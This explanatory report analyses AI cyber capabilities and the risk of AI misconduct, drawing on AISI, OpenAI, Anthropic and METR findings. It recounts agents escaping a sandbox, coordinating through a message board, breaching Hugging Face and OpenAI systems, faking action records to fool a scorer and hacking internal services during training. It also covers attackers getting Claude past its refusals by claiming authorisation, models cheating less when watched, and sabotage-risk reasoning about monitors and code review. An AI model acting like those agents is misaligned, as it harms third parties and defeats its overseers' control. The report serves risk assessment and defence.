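The results below come from two AISI publications, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), and from a joint test with CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart, published as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

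| Model | Attempts that completed the range | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 | 17 |

By August 2026, four closed models had completed the range, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial systems. Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as large as the one between their three and six successes would appear by chance about 37% of the time.

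In long attacks, small differences in an agent's reliability at each step also lead to large differences in its success rate. If an agent completes each step with probability $r$ and can't recover from a failure, it completes all 32 steps with probability $r^{32}$. A 30% success rate then requires $r \approx 0.963$, and 60% requires $r \approx 0.984$. In reality some steps are much harder than others, but a modest improvement in a model can still make an attack that usually failed succeed more often than not.

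The same calculation shows why defenders matter. No one watches the network on the range, and setting off alerts carries no penalty. Suppose real defenders had only a 5% chance of noticing each step and stopped the attack as soon as they noticed one. The chance that all 32 steps went unnoticed would be $0.95^{32}$, about 19%. An agent that completes the undefended range 60% of the time would then succeed about 12% of the time. An attacker who tried 30 such networks could still expect to complete the attack on three or four.

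Nobody knows how often attacks by agents are detected, and an agent told to stay hidden might behave differently. Google says that current attack scaffolds "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, but by late November its blog listed no results from one. Its results so far cover small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered. The FortiGate attacker entered many networks and then got stuck, so a stronger agent could be most useful to someone in that position.

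### The best combination an attacker can assemble

A developer usually tests its model in one scaffold with a fixed budget, while an attacker can try several models and keep whatever works. The Cairn attackers ran some operations on the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Flash and appear to have switched to V4 Pro for targets that were harder to breach. Mediafax's *Un hacker a atacat cu ajutorul AI cel puțin nouă bănci* (2026) reports that an attacker who targeted at least nine South Korean banks in autumn 2026 used Claude Code alongside DeepSeek, GLM and Grok models. Investigators had not established at the time how many of the banks' breaches belonged to this campaign.

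Misuse risk therefore depends on the best combination available to the attacker. If $C(m, s, t)$ is what someone can do with model $m$, scaffold $s$ and tools $t$, and $A$ is the set of combinations that the attacker can obtain and afford, the relevant capability is

$$R(A) = \max_{(m,s,t) \in A} C(m, s, t)$$

A test with a weak scaffold or a small token budget can greatly understate what a model can do. AISI uses a simple scaffold and limits its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, but it says this setup understates the models' abilities. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

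The set $A$ is larger for some attackers than for others. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and concluded that orchestration, the ability to organise models and tools into a working operation, now separates high-risk from low-risk attackers better than technical skill does. Downloadable scaffolds such as Cairn give anyone part of that ability. CyberScoop, a security news site, quotes Anthropic's view that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably indicates who is behind it.

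A model's developer can remove only its own model from $A$. GTG-1002 and the FortiGate attacker relied mostly on open-source tools, and Cairn is also open source. Legitimate testers use the same tools, so AWS warns that finding them on a network does not prove a break-in. Banning them would also deprive defenders, while attackers could keep their copies.

How much a developer limits an attacker by withholding its model depends on the attacker's next best option. If $A'$ is $A$ without that model, the attacker loses $R(A) - R(A')$. This loss is large when the model is far ahead of the others and close to zero when an open-weight model is nearly as good.

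### Refusals and monitoring

Refusals make attackers do extra work, but persistent attackers often get past them. GTG-1002's operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms, and gave it tasks that each looked harmless on their own. In June 2026, Claude Code refused to continue a suspected ransomware operator's intrusion because the target was a live system and the operator had shown no proof of permission. The operator started a new session and claimed to have authorisation, and Claude complied, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026).

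A model has trouble here because authorised testers make much the same requests as attackers, and it can't verify a customer's contract from inside a conversation. Refusing all of them would stop many real tests. (The ransomware operator had other problems with Claude, which edited the settings of an energy utility's firewall and left it unreachable.)

By monitoring what an account does over time, a developer can detect a pattern even when each request seems innocent. Anthropic eventually detected GTG-1002 through its sustained activity, and banned accounts over the next ten days while it investigated. By then the group had already broken into several organisations. Monitoring can still shorten a campaign and let the developer warn victims, but it isn't possible when the model runs on the attacker's own computers.

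Stolen accounts make both monitoring and bans less effective. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated break-ins in 2026 in which attackers used their victims' access to AI models, sometimes costing more than $100,000 in a day. Underground shops resell such access. When a developer closes a stolen account, it also cuts off the paying customer, and the attacker can buy another.

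### Vetted access and GPT-6 Astra

Developers can also offer a restricted model to the public and a more capable one to customers whose identity and purpose they have checked. OpenAI does this through Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak, and Anthropic has a similar system of access levels that grew out of Project Glasswing.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Daybreak's upper tier uses GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for authorised vulnerability research and penetration testing. In OpenAI's own benchmark, it completed 95% of advanced cyber requests, compared with 1.5% for the general model GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of this gap is probably due to Sol refusing requests, since it does well in other cyber tests. The 1.5% figure is also weak evidence of how often Sol would help attackers who disguise their requests or keep trying.

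Vetting gives defenders a lead without relying on the model to infer a stranger's intentions. But it excludes some honest users, perhaps including small organisations such as the clinic, which may lack the staff to apply or the expertise to use a specialist model. It also depends on approved customers keeping their accounts secure.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach Critical, OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra meets the threshold "with the right tools and access", so the rating already assumes that the model is as well equipped as a serious attacker would make it.

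OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections and limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, compared Astra with Sol on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks and 30% of the medium ones, while Sol solved 14% and 15%. Given that lead, restricting access to these capabilities denies attackers a lot of help, at least until another developer releases a similar model without restrictions.

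### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) gives the best estimate of how long that might take. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well on AISI's shorter tasks as Opus 4.6 had four months earlier. On the cyber ranges it matched Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

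The Cairn attackers ran 13 of their 25 operations on GLM-5.2 and the rest on DeepSeek's V4 models, and none of the models refused. So capabilities that were at the frontier in February were available without effective restrictions in June, and attackers were using them in a real campaign by August or September.

A developer that releases a model's weights can't monitor private copies, ban their users or withdraw the model later. People with the weights can also train the model to stop refusing requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks but complied after a few more attempts, so AISI had little need for such training.

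Open-weight models can also be very cheap. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. But many attempts help only if each has some chance of success, and V4 Pro did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and behind the frontier.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, showed how much the lag depends on the task. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. But it could not exploit any of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench to run code of its choice, while the best US models did so with about 20 on average. Open-weight models may therefore catch up sooner at attacking weak networks than at writing difficult exploits.

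For these comparisons, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' safeguards. Ordinary attackers can't do that, so the gap between the models is smaller for them than the gap in scores. If closed models keep refusing an attacker's requests, an open-weight model may already be the best choice.

If the lag of four to seven months also applied to Astra, an open-weight model with similar cyber skills would appear between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the lag could be longer. Defenders would be unwise to count on a longer lag, because many of them take a long time to install fixes.

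## The Hugging Face breach: agents that used their tools beyond their task

In the campaigns described so far, people chose the targets. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at the AI hosting company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. They were taking an internal test of hacking skills, and most were apparently trying to find out how OpenAI would score it.

The breach shows that capable agents may attack outsiders even while noting in their reasoning that they shouldn't. It is weak evidence of how often this would happen in everyday use, because OpenAI had switched off many safeguards and unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. Related cases at Anthropic and in AISI's tests had partly different causes, so the same fix would not work for all of them.

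### A hacking test with impossible tasks

The test was the ExploitGym benchmark, in which each task specifies a flaw in a program that the agent has to exploit to retrieve a hidden string. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

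Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, though OpenAI could redact confidential details from their report.

Each agent had a computer where it could run commands and install software packages. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other. It also left out the safeguards it uses for customers so that it could measure the models' full abilities, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

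ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit through the specified flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

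OpenAI concludes that impossible tasks were an important cause. Running time probably contributed too, since agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join in. An agent with an impossible task tends to run until it uses up its budget.

### What the agents reached

OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents. Some escaped the sandbox through previously unknown flaws in its supporting software. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had found an improvised message board and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

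The attack on Hugging Face peaked on 11 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and gained administrator access to a connected group of servers. They also copied four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets.

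Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that took place over four and a half days, or nearly three a minute, as quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026). Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that much of the work took only 13 hours.

The agents divided up the work. One sent about a tenth of all the assignments posted on the message board while it was active. Others risked failing their own tasks to try an idea that might help the rest. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have, even with a long time to work. If so, a test that runs each agent separately can understate what many copies of a model can do together.

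Agents also attacked OpenAI, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Some of the agents active that day ran on another unreleased model, which was from the same family as GPT-6 Astra but had different later training.

### What they hoped to gain

Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' written reasoning (their chain of thought), concluded that the agents wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face believed they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden strings without exploiting anything. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the string.

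Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. About 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer and about 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or records, though the two motives often overlapped.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the string, so the attack did not improve their scores, and they could have passed by submitting the string days earlier.

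In 21 of the 100 cases, the agents' reasoning included helping other agents or the group. Some agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and a few gave up their remaining chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. OpenAI thinks this behaviour came from training in which agents had worked together with its permission.

Many agents wrote that the attack was out of scope or unethical, but few acted on those concerns. More than 90% of the 533 agents on the message board during the attack joined in. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then treated a "GO" message from another agent as permission. A few declined to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a person.

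The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. They caught it making errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them, since agents running the same model took part in the attack. The counts of motives are therefore rough, but the agents' messages and the work they assigned each other also show clearly that they aimed to fool the scorer.

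At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked records of an agent's actions. The agents seem to have been testing, on a small scale, a way to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, unless the graders and monitors use different records. The agents do not seem to have tried to fake their written reasoning, which is reassuring for anyone who relies on it to monitor them.

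### Missed warnings

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion through its own AI-assisted monitoring and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, safeguards meant to stop attackers blocked their requests for containing real attack commands. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that the Cairn attackers would use a few weeks later. OpenAI had switched off such safeguards for the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

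OpenAI's investigation began with an alert on 19 July about activity in its own systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. In The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, says he strongly believes that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

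Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI could have acted much sooner. In late May, more than six weeks before the attack, an internal team had seen unauthorised internet access, including an agent using a message board. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After agents caused an outage on 4 July, responders found that the agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the people leading the response still didn't realise how much the agents were communicating.

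OpenAI did not knowingly end the attack. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, probably because an unrelated process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped running the research model and locked away its weights. It is also adding separate layers of isolation around risky agents, so that one compromised service doesn't open a route to the internet. It now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training through rewards for attempts at tasks) that use tools. For models in Astra's class, the requirement covers all tool use.

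The most serious alerts now go to staff at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This addresses the failure in June, when people saw the alert and let the test continue.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so it could do worse on an attack that looks different, or with a model that writes down less of its reasoning.

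OpenAI now also trains its models to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents, and rewards them for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It hasn't yet published evidence of how well this training works on tasks that last several days.

### Anthropic's breaches and AISI's tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and broke into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic found all three within two days of starting to look. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest to April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months.

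According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, six of the 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet were affected, or about one in 23,500.

Claude could reach the internet without breaking out of a sandbox because of a "configuration error", according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026). The three models also assumed that they were still inside a simulation, where breaking into the target would have been the task. But Paganini (2026) reports in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* that the models behaved differently from one another once there was evidence that the targets were real. A mistaken belief that the target is simulated explains why an agent starts such an attack, but not why it would continue after seeing good evidence that the target is real.

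AISI has looked for this kind of behaviour. In 122 runs with internet access, it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs (8% of runs, 95% confidence interval roughly 4% to 14%).

In a separate test, AISI put agents in a simulated environment where they could carry out a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that others will install. Nobody had asked them to, and the targets were outside their task. GPT-6 Astra completed the attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. AISI tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, and the attack could not reach any real system.

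### Capability, limits and disposition

These cases involve three causes that are easy to confuse, because tool access brings them together:

- Capability is what an agent can do with its tools if it tries.
- A badly drawn limit gives an agent access that its operator didn't intend, or fails to make clear what is off limits.
- Disposition is an agent's tendency to go beyond its task when it has the chance.

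One way to separate the causes is to ask whether an incident would still have happened without each one. At Hugging Face, all three were probably necessary. Less capable agents would not have escaped the sandbox even if they tried to cheat, and a better sandbox might have contained even these agents. Agents that gave up on impossible tasks would have had no reason to leave. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considered the breach a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions) as much as a failure of security.

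The agents had clear instructions and often wrote that they were exceeding them. This is unusually strong evidence that they did so because of their disposition, so a better description of the task would not have helped much.

| Case | Capability | Badly drawn limit | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Strong evidence | Strong evidence | Strong evidence |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Some: the agents broke into real systems | Main cause | Unclear: the models thought the targets were simulated |
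| AISI's 122 runs | Little: the agents already had internet access | Unclear | Main evidence |
| AISI's simulated attack | Strong evidence, especially for Astra | None: the access was part of the test | Some, but hard to separate from capability |

The simulated attack shows why capability and disposition are hard to tell apart. An agent completes an attack only if it tries and then succeeds, so

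$$P(\text{completes}) = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{tries})$$

If both models had tried the attack in 40% of runs, Astra would have succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%, and the difference in their completion rates would come entirely from skill. If instead they were equally skilled, Astra would have tried 4.6 times as often as Sol. The completion rates alone fit either explanation, or a mixture of the two.

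Each cause needs a different remedy. Anthropic could prevent a repeat of its breaches largely by checking network settings and telling its models which systems are real. For Astra, a developer would want to know how often the model tries, because training might reduce that. Reducing the model's skill at attacking software would also make it less useful to defenders.

### From hacking tests to ordinary use

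The rates in these tests don't apply to ordinary use. OpenAI's agents had a task that called for hacking, often with no legitimate way to finish it, and in some cases they had far larger reasoning budgets than customers can buy. They also lacked the usual instructions to stay within bounds and the second model that normally reviews risky actions. In experiments it describes as preliminary, OpenAI later found that its production scaffold and instructions could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

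The 90% rate at which agents joined the attack applies only to those already on the message board. These were a small minority of the agents OpenAI had launched, and most of them had gone looking for a way to cheat.

The behaviour also appeared outside hacking tests. In May, during training, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked documents that it couldn't open, because OpenAI had blocked its internet access. It attacked an internal service to try to reach the documents, but failed. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the site's interface didn't allow, so it took control of the underlying computer and changed the time there. OpenAI unintentionally rewarded this behaviour, and found that such probing became more common over part of the training.

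Any office can have a missing file or a form without the right field, so the evidence suggests that agents may exceed their permissions in ordinary work when a task is broken. It doesn't show how often this happens. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

A low rate per agent can also be misleading when a company runs many agents, as a low success rate per attempt was in Naptime. If each of 20,000 agents independently had a one in 1,000 chance of starting a serious breach, at least one breach would be practically certain. If safeguards made each agent 100 times less likely to start one, the chance would still be about 18%. At Hugging Face, agents also shared what they found, so others could quickly make use of one agent's success.

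OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, says it might be the last one. The incident can't confirm that prediction, which is about future models. The agents were trying to get a better score, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they were trying to gain lasting power or harm people. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

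The incident does show that control risk doesn't require such aims. The agents took actions that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and OpenAI neither prevented them nor noticed the attack until it was over. Hugging Face could replace its credentials and rebuild its servers, but it couldn't undo the copying of its private data. For now, this risk is probably greatest inside AI companies, which run their newest models in large numbers and sometimes without the safeguards that customers get.

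## AI that writes its developer's code: sabotage from the inside

AI companies also use agents for much of their everyday programming. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its main codebase in May 2026. An agent doing this work has white-box access from the start, so it doesn't need to break in. It could do harm by deliberately writing bad code.

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its own models' misconduct as "very low" until August 2026, when it raised the rating to "low". The new rating is plausible for current models, but it depends on how the models behave and whether Anthropic would notice sabotage, not on the models lacking tools. Restricting tools would do more to prevent sabotage than to prevent misuse, but AI companies would lose much of the work they want from their agents.

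### How much of the code Claude writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company can attribute 80% of its merged lines of code to Claude, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include code generated by other software. Company leaders have estimated 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier version of that claim.

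Line counts measure how much code Claude writes, but not how important that code is. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Engineers still direct and review the work. Knowing how much code goes into use without a person reading it closely would be more useful for judging the risk of sabotage, but Anthropic doesn't give that figure.

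Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of suggesting it for an engineer to copy and paste. Models also improved over this period, so tool access may not explain all of the increase, but a company that stopped its agents from running code would probably lose much of the gain.

### Reading, writing and running code

Suppose the supplier of the clinic's booking program uses an AI agent. With read access, the agent can learn how the program works, where its checks are weak and which other systems it connects to. Read access doesn't let the agent change the program, but if it reviews code, it can leave a flaw out of its report.

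With write access, the agent could remove the length check, or weaken the test that would have shown it was missing. At an AI company, the files it can change might include training data for the next model or the code that scores a safety experiment. A proposed change normally has no effect until a person or an automated process accepts it.

An agent that can run code can test its work and correct mistakes, as the model did in Naptime. It can also act immediately, with whatever permissions the computer gives it. Anthropic describes a case in which an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time and found the cause in about two hours, instead of the usual two to three days. An agent that wanted to sabotage those jobs could have used the same access, without waiting for anyone to approve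 a change.

### What Anthropic's risk reports consider

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists eight ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the blogger thezvi goes through in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A model could hold back its effort on safety research or undermine particular projects. It could plant backdoors in code or corrupt training data to help later models with bad aims. It could copy itself out of the company, or keep running inside it without permission. It could also interfere with research at other AI developers or with decisions in major governments.

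The report counts only intentional harm, so it leaves out sloppy code and honest mistakes. In thezvi's view this is too narrow, because much of the damage in OpenAI's recent incidents was a side effect of what the agents were trying to do. This is a good objection, since an agent that tampers with a training system to get a better score can ruin a safety experiment as thoroughly as one that means to.

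The August report divides the risk by type of misalignment and treats each part as a product of three factors:

$$R = \sum_i P_i \times H_i \times U_i$$

Here $P_i$ is the probability that misalignment of type $i$ occurs, $H_i$ is the expected harm if it does, and $U_i$ is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The three types are misbehaviour Anthropic already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour widely, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. The formula is true by definition, as thezvi points out, and nobody knows how to measure most of its terms.

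### The evidence and the objections

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 calls a serious impact "highly plausible" if AI did major technical work with very little oversight. It nevertheless rates the risk from this model as very low, mainly because experience with earlier models gave little reason to expect dangerous goals, tests of Opus 4.6 found none, and the model was too unreliable on complex tasks to have deceived its testers.

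The argument from unreliability may not hold for long. In its first report of this kind, Anthropic (2025) found the evidence most reassuring about harm that would require a long plan carried out reliably and without detection. Anthropic now says that the length of task a model can complete doubles about every four months, which would be an eightfold increase in a year.

The August report's main claim is that models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", the ability to undermine oversight without leaving visible signs. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong. It estimates $P_i$ partly from not having seen severe misalignment, and it can reduce $U_i$ only by noticing trouble. If models could hide their actions so well that both factors were ten times higher than Anthropic thinks, that part of the risk would be 100 times higher.

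METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the first report that the risk was low, but disputed that misaligned reasoning would have shown up in Anthropic's evaluations. An experiment in the August report gives this doubt some support. Anthropic trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means, then gave it impossible programming tasks. The model cheated significantly less when told that the test was checking for cheating. This shows that good behaviour in an obvious test can be misleading, though not that Anthropic's ordinary models behave this way, since this one was trained to cheat.

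Lynch, Hughes and colleagues also saw frontier models covertly change code in simulated high-stakes situations. In another simulation, models mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These were constructed scenarios, so they show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is in real work.

METR had fewer complaints about the February report's presentation. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. METR was more critical of a separate assessment of whether Opus 4.6 could automate research. Because models had reached the top of most relevant tests, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR thought didn't adequately support the conclusion. This uncertainty also applies to sabotage, because a model can undermine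 more of the research if it can do more of it.

Anthropic's rating of the risk from its models has risen only slightly. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) put the risk from Mythos Preview at very low, but higher than for earlier models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised the rating to "low" in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents. By then Anthropic was also using Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The blogger thezvi leans towards "medium", but notes that these labels have no strict definitions. Anthropic's June system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 gave the risk as "low" in one place and "very low" in another before the company corrected it.

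### Agents at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risk of rogue deployments by agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a rogue deployment, agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. According to URIBurner's machine-generated summary of the report, the central finding is that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. METR did not observe long-term power-seeking goals.

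METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than reports on a single model at its public release. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, for example, so an assessment tied to release would never cover it, even though employees already use it.

### A model that can only write text

A company could restrict its model to text and have people do everything else. The model could still give an engineer flawed code or bad advice, such as saying that the booking program doesn't need a length check. It could also notice a flaw and not mention it. But a person would have to act on what it wrote.

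How much this protects the company depends on how carefully people check the model's output. In the hacking contest that Tang and colleagues studied, people rejected fewer than 1% of a chatbot's commands, although engineers working on important systems are presumably more careful. If someone runs every suggestion and pastes back the result, the model gets much of the benefit of running code itself, but more slowly.

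Leaving out a flaw is hard to detect because it produces nothing to inspect. OpenAI's o3 failed to report a known Linux flaw in more than 90 of Heelan's 100 runs, with no sign of bad intent. If an honest model reports a certain flaw with probability $h$ and a saboteur never reports it, silence is

$$\frac{1}{1-h}$$

times as likely from the saboteur. This is about 1.09 when $h$ is 8%, so silence from a model like o3 means almost nothing. With a model that normally finds 90% of such flaws the ratio is 10, and silence is much more suspicious. But someone has to know the flaw is there to notice the silence.

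Anthropic makes a related argument about agents that do have tools. Its August report treats a step without a tool call as unable to do harm, but thezvi replies that the agent might use the step to plan or to persuade the user. Text alone doesn't change a file, but it can affect what the agent or the user does next.

### One model with two success rates

Suppose that a harmful task requires working code, and that a model succeeds in 5% of attempts when it can't run code and 60% when it can.

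The 5% provides little reassurance about misuse. Attackers can run the code themselves, so the 60% is more relevant even if the developer offers only a chatbot.

Inside a company, the operator decides whether the model can run code, so 5% may be the right figure for a single attempt. But an agent that works there for months has many opportunities. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds and $c$ the chance that someone notices a failed attempt and stops the agent. If the agent keeps trying, the chance that it succeeds before anyone stops it is

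$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \left[(1-p)(1-c)\right]^k p = \frac{p}{p + c(1-p)}$$

| Chance that someone notices a failed attempt | Model can't run code ($p$ = 5%) | Model can run code ($p$ = 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 60% |
| 20% | 21% | 88% |
| 2% | 72% | 99% |

Stopping the model from running code therefore helps a lot if the operator usually notices failed attempts, but much less if the operator rarely does. The calculation assumes that the model keeps trying to do harm and that nobody catches a successful attempt in time.

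A model can carry out some sabotage, such as leaving out a length check, without testing it. A low score at writing exploits without tools is therefore weak evidence that the model couldn't do harm this way.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that policymakers should assess Mythos Preview for loss of control as well as misuse. The same restriction can affect these two risks very differently.

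| | Misuse by an outsider | Sabotage by an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tools | The attacker | The operator |
| What is known of the target | Usually what outsiders can see, unless the code is public or stolen | Often the source code, internal documents and configuration |
| Which capability score counts | The best score with any tools the attacker can get (60% in the example) | The score with the tools the operator grants (5% or 60%), together with how often the model tries and how well it can hide |
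| What restricting tools achieves | Little, because the attacker can supply others | Limits what the model can do without a person, but also makes it less useful |

### Who checks the code

An AI company has advantages over its own agents that victims of outside attacks usually lack. It owns the code, so it can inspect every proposed change and restore an earlier version. It can also log what each agent does and control what it may read, change or run. Anthropic used Model 2 in a limited internal deployment with better controls before allowing wider use.

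These advantages help less if nobody has time to use them. If engineers merge eight times as much code but spend the same hours reviewing it, each line gets an eighth of the attention. Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can merge, and thezvi infers from the August report that people no longer do most internal code reviews.

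Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, since the company's engineers had missed these bugs, but a deliberately hidden flaw could be harder to find than an accidental one.

A second reviewer helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two independent reviewers that each catch a third of bugs would together catch $1 - (2/3)^2$, or about 56%. Two copies of the same model would probably find many of the same bugs, so the total could stay close to a third. The reviewer at the time of the August report was Opus 4.8, which is older than Model 2. It may be less likely to share a newer model's hidden faults, but also less able to spot a flaw that a stronger model has hidden well. A model from another company would probably be more independent, as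 OpenAI's discoveries in Firefox suggest, but an AI company may not want to show its code to a competitor's model.

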